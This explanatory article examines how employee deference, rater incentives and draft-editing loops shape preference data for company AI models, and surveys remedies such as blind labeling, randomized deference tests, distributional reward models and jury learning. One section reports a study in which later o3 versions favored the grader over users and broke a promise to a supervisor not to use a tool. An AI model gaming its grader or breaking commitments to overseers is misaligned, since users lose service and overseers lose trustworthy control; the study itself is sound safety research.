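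Ratings also favor agreement less than the usual explanation of sycophancy implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so the preference depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

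Employees who defer to their bosses may produce a model that defers to bosses, but this is still a hypothesis. Their labels could teach this directly only if the requests revealed who is senior, for example through job titles in email signatures, and the raters favored answers that agreed with those people. A model trained on labels that show only which reply won can learn the boss's preferences but not whom to obey. To test the hypothesis convincingly, researchers could train one copy of a model on labels from people who could see their boss's opinion and another on labels from people who couldn't, then compare how the copies respond to senior people.

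### When the scorer isn't the person the model serves

The people who score a model's answers are often not the people it serves. At the bank, compliance staff might write the criteria for scoring drafts, while customers receive the replies. If the two groups want different things, training could teach the model to satisfy the scorers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model aims to please the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during reinforcement learning. A model with that aim behaves identically to one that aims to help users as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the grader's rewards and users' wishes.

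They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then compared how the copies behaved:

pull of the grader = how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and users don't − how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader doesn't

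A positive result means the model favors the grader's preferences. The two sides need opposite preferences because, in early trials with documents about only one side, models inferred that the other side wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it did poorly with a model trained to please users.

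They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They measured three style choices across 14 coding tests, using log-odds instead of percentages so that very common and very rare choices were comparable. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When users and leadership disagreed, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

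The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the documents said the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

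OpenAI's leadership had the highest formal rank in this experiment, but the late version followed the grader. Control over the score mattered more than rank. By analogy, a compliance team whose criteria are used to score every draft could influence a bank's assistant more than the chief executive could, even if the chief executive gave clear instructions.

The support for that inference is limited. The grader was software, not a manager, and the evidence comes from one training run on mostly short programming tasks, where some tests showed only a weak increase. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples also applies much less training pressure than o3 received. Reinforcement learning services like Microsoft's are a closer match than supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a grader. The result is a reason to test whether a company's model serves its users when their needs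 conflict with the scoring criteria, but it doesn't show that the model will fail.

### How drafts become labels

Once a company deploys its model, the model helps produce the next round of training data. It drafts a reply, an employee accepts or edits the draft, and the company saves the result as an example of a good reply. The employee now starts from the model's answer rather than judging from scratch.

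*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how people correct such suggestions in a randomized experiment with 2,784 US online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

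The researchers randomly varied three things. Some workers who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. They then scored the remaining seven tables.

Having to enter the correct figure made workers reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect. But the bonus was only £0.75, and many workers may have thought they had little chance of winning it.

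Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with more negative views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about these workers might explain the difference. If the pattern holds in companies, the skeptical non-users in Kemp's survey may include the employees most likely to catch a model's mistakes.

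Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the rules for valid figures. A wrong filing deadline is like the second kind, because it looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. It also involved online workers with no boss. An employee who knows that the director approved the model may be even less willing to correct it.

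Beck and colleagues also point out that agreement between raters can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion, just as it can when they all defer to the same boss.

### A preference that outlasts its author

In the support department described earlier, deference to the director produced a model that writes nearly every reply in style A, which leaves out the apology. The director then leaves. The successor also likes A but never says so, so nobody has a reason to defer now. Of the 20 people in the department, 13 still prefer B, but the model drafts every reply.

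Suppose that people who get a draft in the style they dislike rewrite it 20% of the time and otherwise send it as it is. If everyone handles the same number of drafts, the share of finished replies in style A is

new share of A = 0.8 × old share of A + 0.2 × 35%

where 35% is the share of the department that prefers A. Starting from a model that always writes A, 87% of the finished replies are in style A. If the company trains the next model to reproduce that mix, and repeats the process, A's share falls to about 77% in the next round and below half only in the seventh.

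If training amplifies majorities, the director's preference for A may never fade. With an 87% majority for A, training would restore A to nearly every draft, and the next round would begin where the last one did. To prevent this, people who prefer B would have to rewrite more than 77% of the drafts they dislike. Most of the department disagrees with the director's preference, but it would survive because rewriting takes effort.

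These rates are invented, and no study has followed such a loop through a company. The nearest evidence comes from simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, in which AI agents repeatedly saw one another's opinions. Dolan reports that a few agents programmed never to change their minds could convert the rest of a group, and that the group kept the new opinion even after the researchers removed those agents. The groups included no people who could edit the result.

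The loop could also change what people want. New agents who have seen only drafts in style A may assume it is the company's style and come to prefer it. A later vote would then favor A and reflect what those agents actually prefer.

### What would interrupt the loop

One way to avoid this is to stop treating every accepted draft as an endorsement. Of 1,000 drafts in style A, the department would rewrite 130 in style B and send 870 unchanged. If the company saves all the finished replies as examples, A outnumbers B by 870 to 130. If it saves only the edits, as comparisons between the draft and the rewrite, all 130 comparisons favor B. Using only the edits would end the director's control over the style, but it would give that control to whoever edits most and ignore everyone who was happy with the draft.

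Asking people to compare the two styles without telling them which one the model drafted would avoid both problems, and B would then win by 13 to 7. The result would still depend on which model the company trains next. With β at 0.1, the original deferential vote had moved the odds from even to about 490 to 1 in favor of A. If the company continues from that model, the honest vote divides the odds by 490, which only brings them back to even, so the model writes half its replies in style A. If the company returns to the model it had before the director's influence, the same vote reduces A to 0.2% of replies.

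Factual mistakes need a different remedy, because a vote won't correct a deadline that all the voters have learned wrong. In the simulated company, Ma and colleagues added an independent check of the evidence before a reviewer's explanation became official. The vendor wasn't blamed in any of 20 new runs with one model. The bank could similarly check every deadline in a saved reply against the written policy before training on that reply.

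Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody makes extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion. The company would also need to record who made each label and when, so that it can find and exclude the departed director's labels and those of the agents who copied them.

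## How to collect feedback and test it for deference

Companies can counter deference before labeling, during labeling, and in how they store the results. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other settings, including psychology, economics and studies of labeling firms, so a company should also test its own staff for deference, which takes a few hundred labels.

### Sorting the questions first

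Before labeling starts, the bank can write down which questions the head of disputes gets to settle. Otherwise, its clerks can't tell when to copy the head's answers.

| Question about a draft reply | Kind of question | Who or what settles it | Instruction to clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it offer to waive the fee? | Company policy | The head of disputes | "Apply the fee policy, even if you disagree with it" |
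| Is the filing deadline right? | Fact | The written rules | "Answer from what you know, and look it up if unsure" |
| Which of two acceptable replies reads better? | Taste | A vote of clerks or customers | "Give your own opinion" |

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a similar scale at the technology company Cisco. One end covers things anyone can observe, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. The middle covers categories that guidelines can define but that still leave ambiguous cases, such as the contents of an unclear image. The other end covers judgments that draw on personal experience, such as whether a text is sexist. Disagreement about the count is an error to correct, while disagreement about sexism is information to keep. The scale doesn't cover company policy, where a label can be wrong because it contradicts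 a decision, even if every rater dislikes that decision.

A small pilot can show whether a question needs clearer instructions or depends on people's own judgment. Kraus and Kroll suggest looking at the disagreements and asking whether clearer instructions would remove them. More detailed instructions don't always help. They retell the story of a research team whose precise definition of television violence led raters to agree closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

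Sorting takes a few meetings, and it can go wrong if the head does it alone. If the head is wrong about the deadline but files it under policy, nobody can challenge the mistake, so someone outside the department should be able to object. Asking separate questions also requires more clicks per draft, and Kern and colleagues found that changing the layout can itself change the labels.

### Hiding the boss's view during labeling

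Raters should record a first label before they see anyone else's, because doing so greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. They can still discuss difficult drafts afterward and change their minds, as long as the company keeps both the first and the revised labels. The main drawback is that several people have to judge the same draft separately.

The software should also hide superiors' labels, including an adjudicator's earlier decisions. It can't hide what the director said at a meeting, so the director has to keep quiet about drafts that staff haven't labeled yet. If the director knows something raters can check and apply to other drafts, such as "The limit is 90 days," it belongs in the instructions. A verdict such as "I'd reject this one" doesn't, because it only gives raters the answer for that draft.

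Companies should keep labels out of performance reviews, because a rater who gains from matching the manager has the incentive Prendergast described. But raters then have less reason to read carefully, as Prendergast also noted. A company can check for carelessness with a few items that written policy clearly settles. Someone other than the raters' manager should run the check and tell the manager only whether each person did the work. Raters also need to know about this arrangement, since some of Deutsch and Gerard's students never realized their answers were anonymous.

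### What to record

For each label, the company should keep:

- the original label, and whether the rater could see anyone else's view
- a code for the rater, with their role at the time and the date
- every later change, with the role of the person who made it and the reason

Storage costs almost nothing, but adjudicators have to write a sentence each time they overrule someone. Others can check a reason such as "Contradicts the fee policy." If an adjudicator's reasons for changing factual labels rarely mention a rule or a source, the company has grounds to review those labels.

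Keeping the original labels also lets a company later change whose judgment counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can rarely afford to collect a new dataset whenever the relevant people change. With the original labels, the support department could drop a departed director's labels or count each person once, and then retrain. With only the final labels, it would have to ask everyone again.

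### A randomized test

Suppose a director privately judges 400 drafts as acceptable or not. Software randomly selects 200 to show with the director's verdict and shows the other 200 without it. Twenty raters each judge ten drafts with the verdict and ten without, and no draft goes to more than one rater. Because the selection is random, any other difference between the two sets of drafts is due to chance.

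Raters agree with the director on 90 of the 200 drafts when the verdict is hidden (45%) and on 120 of the 200 when it is visible (60%). If every label is independent of the others, the uncertainty in the 15-point gap is

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

95% interval = 15 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about 5 to 25 points

With the verdict hidden, raters disagreed with the director on 55% of drafts, and those are the only labels that deference could change. The deference rate is therefore

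(60 − 45) / (100 − 45) = 15 / 55 = 27%

with a 95% interval of about 10% to 41%. This assumes that nobody moves away from the director's view. If a few ambitious raters contradict the director to look independent, 15 points is only the net effect, and more than 27% of the opposing labels switched.

The interval is too narrow because the labels come from only 20 people. A rate of 27% could mean that everyone gives way on about a quarter of disagreements, or that five or six people always give way and the rest never do. In the second case, a different group of 20 might include two such people or ten. It is safer to calculate the gap separately for each rater and base the interval on the spread of those 20 gaps. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 30 / √20, or 6.7 points, and the 95% interval widens to about 1 to 29 points. Recruiting more raters would narrow it more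 reliably than collecting more labels from the same ones.

A test of this size can miss modest deference. The company would need about 1,560 independent labels in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50%. If a small department finds no clear gap in 400 labels, its staff may still sometimes defer.

If a company has people label drafts, shows them the director's verdict and asks again, it also needs a comparison group that labels the drafts twice without seeing the verdict. People often change their answers for no apparent reason, and some of these changes would happen to move toward the director's verdict. In PRISM, one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to more than half of the near-identical pairs they had rated. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10,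 50 and 100 on different occasions. The randomized test avoids this problem because unstable answers affect both conditions.

### Learning from the director or giving in

Agreement with the director can also rise because the director knows more than the raters and they sensibly trust that judgment. Items with known answers help to distinguish this trust from giving in, as long as the answers come from a source other than the director.

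Suppose the company adds 100 factual items, and the director is right about 80 of them. Raters who can't see the director's answer are right 70% of the time. The table shows two possible results when raters can see the director's answer.

| | Director hidden | Director visible, raters selective | Director visible, raters copy regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy where the director is right | 70% | 85% | 85% |
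| Raters' accuracy where the director is wrong | 70% | 63% | 35% |
| Raters' accuracy overall | 70% | 81% | 75% |

On the 20 items that the director gets wrong, selective raters give up one in ten of their correct answers, while the others give up half. Overall accuracy rises in both cases, so a company that looked only at the last row might conclude that showing the director's answer is harmless. Since so few items show the difference, several raters should label each of them.

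The most informative items are those that nearly everyone answers correctly when the director's view is hidden. A clerk who processes disputes every day has little to learn from a director who believes the limit is 60 days, so a switch to 60 probably reflects pressure. The clerk may also have come to doubt the right answer, as some of Asch's students came to doubt what they could plainly see.

Questions of taste have no known answers, but the company can add a third condition in which raters see the director's view and label anonymously. Suppose agreement with the director is 45% when the view is hidden, 54% when anonymous raters can see it, and 60% when the director can also see who gave each label. The first nine points would come mostly from raters using the director's view as a guide, and the other six from raters being identifiable. On questions of company policy, raters are supposed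 to follow the director, so a rise in agreement may just mean the written policy was unclear.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

Even when people label honestly, their disagreements can be lost when training combines the labels into one set of scores. Several methods preserve the disagreement, but each requires someone in the company to make a choice.

| Method | What it outputs | What someone must still choose |
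|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | A range of scores for each answer | How cautiously to act on the range |
| Jury learning | The predicted verdict of a chosen mix of raters | Who is on the jury, and in what proportions |
| Training for the worst-off group | One model for everyone | The groups, and whether the least satisfied one should get priority |
| Group-conditioned model | Different answers for different groups of users | The groups, and how to tell who belongs to them |

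The distributional reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues doesn't need to know who gave a label. In one version, it predicts an average score and a spread for each answer, and training fits them to the recorded comparisons with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average A − average B) / √(spread A² + spread B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose reply A has an average of 6 and a spread of 2, while reply B has an average of 5 and a spread of 1. Raters would prefer A about 67% of the time. A cautious company could instead score each reply near the bottom of its range, at the level that only 1% of scores fall below. A then gets 1.3 and B gets 2.7, so the company would choose the reply that fewer people strongly dislike.

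Scoring answers cautiously helped in Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test. The ordinary reward model trained on mixed labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the distributional model did so 32% of the time when it used each answer's average score, but only 13% when it used the bottom 1% of each answer's scores, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

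Siththaranjan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden differences in how people judged them. The share was 89% for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined. A company could calculate the same share for managers' labels, agents' labels and the two combined. A similar drop in the combined set would suggest that managers and agents are judging different things.

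Jury learning shows who disagrees as well as how much. Gordon and colleagues built a classifier for toxic comments that predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities were asked to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

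A bank could specify a jury of two compliance officers and four clerks, and would then have to state openly how much each role counts. But if the bank has only one compliance director, a seat for that role would just reproduce that person's habits. And if the clerks deferred when they labeled, their predicted votes would reflect that deference.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In the support department, seven people prefer brief replies and 13 prefer warm ones. Suppose each of them scores three styles from 0 to 10: brief, warm, and a compromise with a one-line apology.

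| Style | Score from the seven | Score from the 13 | Average per person | Average of the two groups | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief, no apology | 10 | 3 | 5.45 | 6.5 | 3 |
| B: warm, with an apology | 2 | 9 | 6.55 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B wins if every person counts equally, A wins if each group counts equally, and the compromise wins if the company wants the less satisfied group to be as satisfied as possible. The scores don't determine which rule the company should use.

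*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the last of these rules. Its method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model, improving at each step the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

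The test used raters simulated by GPT-4. A single reward model shared by two equal-sized groups with different tastes predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy for that same group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. With equal groups, ordinary training produced answers that beat the starting model's 56% of the time by one group's standards and 52% by the other's. The new method raised these rates to 57.5% and 60%.

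The method doesn't require job titles, so it could find a divide between managers and agents that nobody had thought to look for. But it protects the least satisfied group regardless of its size, rank or reasons. If the director and two allies have unusual tastes, training may prioritize their preferences over everyone else's.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* that this rule can also hold back everyone else. They propose using a plain average when groups are about equally satisfied, and otherwise giving extra weight to the groups the model has served worst. Their groups were countries in an opinion survey. The new rule treated them more equally than the alternatives did, with competitive scores overall.

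### Different answers for different groups

A model can satisfy different users with different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. Their method needs only one comparison from each rater.

They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the average rating of the best fixed mix of coffees by the method's average rating, so 1 means the method did as well as the best mix and higher numbers are worse. The worst-off group's score was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with a standard method that learned one mix from everyone's preferences and served it to everyone. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning, scored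 1.12. The standard method had raised the overall average but left some groups worse off than no learning would have.

Someone has to name the groups before training, and the system needs a record of which ones each user belongs to. Guarantees are also weaker for small groups, because the possible error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons a group gives. A leadership team that gave 25 comparisons has about four times the possible error of a staff group that gave 400.

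An internal assistant could use this method to write short summaries for executives and detailed ones for engineers. The method would be a poor choice for questions of fact, since the answer, such as a filing deadline, is the same for everyone. It could also isolate leaders if the assistant gave them only the kind of answers that leaders like. The raters' groups may be irrelevant for replies to customers, who don't belong to any of them.

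Whichever method a company uses, it should check the results for each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split. Wu and Bodhwani also ask developers to state whose preferences define success and what the model should do with disagreement. The model could present the range of views, follow one that the user names, or give each answer as often as people do. Few researchers have trained models to do the last of these, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026).

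### Rewarding raters who turn out to be right

If the truth eventually comes out, a company can use it to reward honest labels. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, ask each rater how likely it is that one of two answers is correct. The system combines these probabilities in a weighted average and trains the model on the result. Once it learns the truth, it updates each rater's weight:

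new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how quickly weights change. The error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

Squaring the error makes honesty the best strategy for a rater who wants influence. A rater who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct and reports 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. With α at 0.05, a rater whose average error is 0.05 would have about 56 times as much weight after 500 rounds as one whose average error is 0.21.

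Other rules can reward exaggeration. In Hao and Duan's example, raters get full weight if their estimate is within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight if it is within 0.5, and none beyond that. Someone who believes an answer is 60% likely to be correct can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 60% and 0.6 if they report 80%. Hao and Duan also prove that methods like Dawid and Skene's can reward raters for agreeing with the majority.

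Hao and Duan tested their rule by training GPT-2, a small, older model, to recognize whether a radio channel was in use. The rule outperformed the others they tried. Someone can later verify the answers to such questions, just as road sensors can confirm a driver's report of congestion. Hao and Duan note that answers to ordinary crowdsourcing tasks can't be checked this way.

A company could use the rule for predictions such as whether a customer will reopen a complaint, or for refund decisions that independent auditors later review. It can't use the rule for tone, because no later event reveals whether a reply was warm enough. If the company used the director's verdict in place of the truth, raters would do best by predicting that verdict, the same incentive as in the pay scheme that produces yes-men. Hao and Duan show that the rule tolerates occasional mistakes in the verified answers,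 but only if the mistakes are random and unrelated to what raters report.

The proof also assumes that raters want as much influence as possible over the combined answer. An employee who cares more about a promotion may still report what the boss wants to hear, so the rule works best if the boss can't see individual reports.

### When leaders should prevail

Leaders may object that the company is theirs to run, and that if the director wants brief replies without apologies, staff who prefer warm ones have no right to outvote the director through the training data.

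This is correct on matters of policy and house style, but it doesn't justify asking 16 agents to guess the director's preference. The director can write the rule down or personally label a hundred examples. That is cheaper, produces fewer wrong guesses, makes clear who is responsible for the result, and makes the preference easy to find and remove when the director leaves.

Independent labels can still be useful to a director who intends to overrule them. If 13 of 20 people think customers will resent the missing apology, the director can weigh that and still keep the rule. Kraus and Kroll go further, arguing that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on those users' preferences. Their argument is about what makes a model work well, not who has the right to decide, but a director who wants satisfied customers has reason to consider it.

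This authority does not extend to facts such as the filing deadline. Staff may also resent giving opinions that never change anything, so the company should ask for independent labels only where it is willing to consider them.

### Privacy in small teams

Recording roles can expose people. In a department with one director and three team leads, the word "director" next to a label identifies who gave it. Summaries can also expose individual preferences. If the support department announces that 13 of 20 people prefer style B, including 12 of the 16 agents, then exactly one of the four senior people prefers B. Everyone knows the director prefers A, so one of the three leads must have disagreed with the director.

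The company can store codes instead of names, keep the list that matches codes to names outside the department, and replace job titles with broad bands such as "sets other people's pay" and "doesn't". It can also withhold results for groups of fewer than, say, five people, and any totals that would let someone work out those results by subtraction. Codes are enough for the randomized test, which requires matching labels from the same person but not identifying that person.

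Srewa and colleagues' system keeps the original preference data within each group and sends only the group's scores to a central server. This protects members of large groups, but if a director is the only member of a group, the group's scores still reveal that director's preferences.

Jury learning raises a harder problem because it predicts how particular people would judge items they have never seen. A manager with access could look up what a clerk would probably say about the manager's decisions. A company that uses jury learning should restrict access to individual predictions and shouldn't make them for small teams.

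If the company protects raters by recording only broad bands of rank and keeping no list that matches labels to people, it can't find and remove a departed director's labels. It could instead have someone outside the chain of command, such as a data protection officer, keep the list and use it only for stated purposes.
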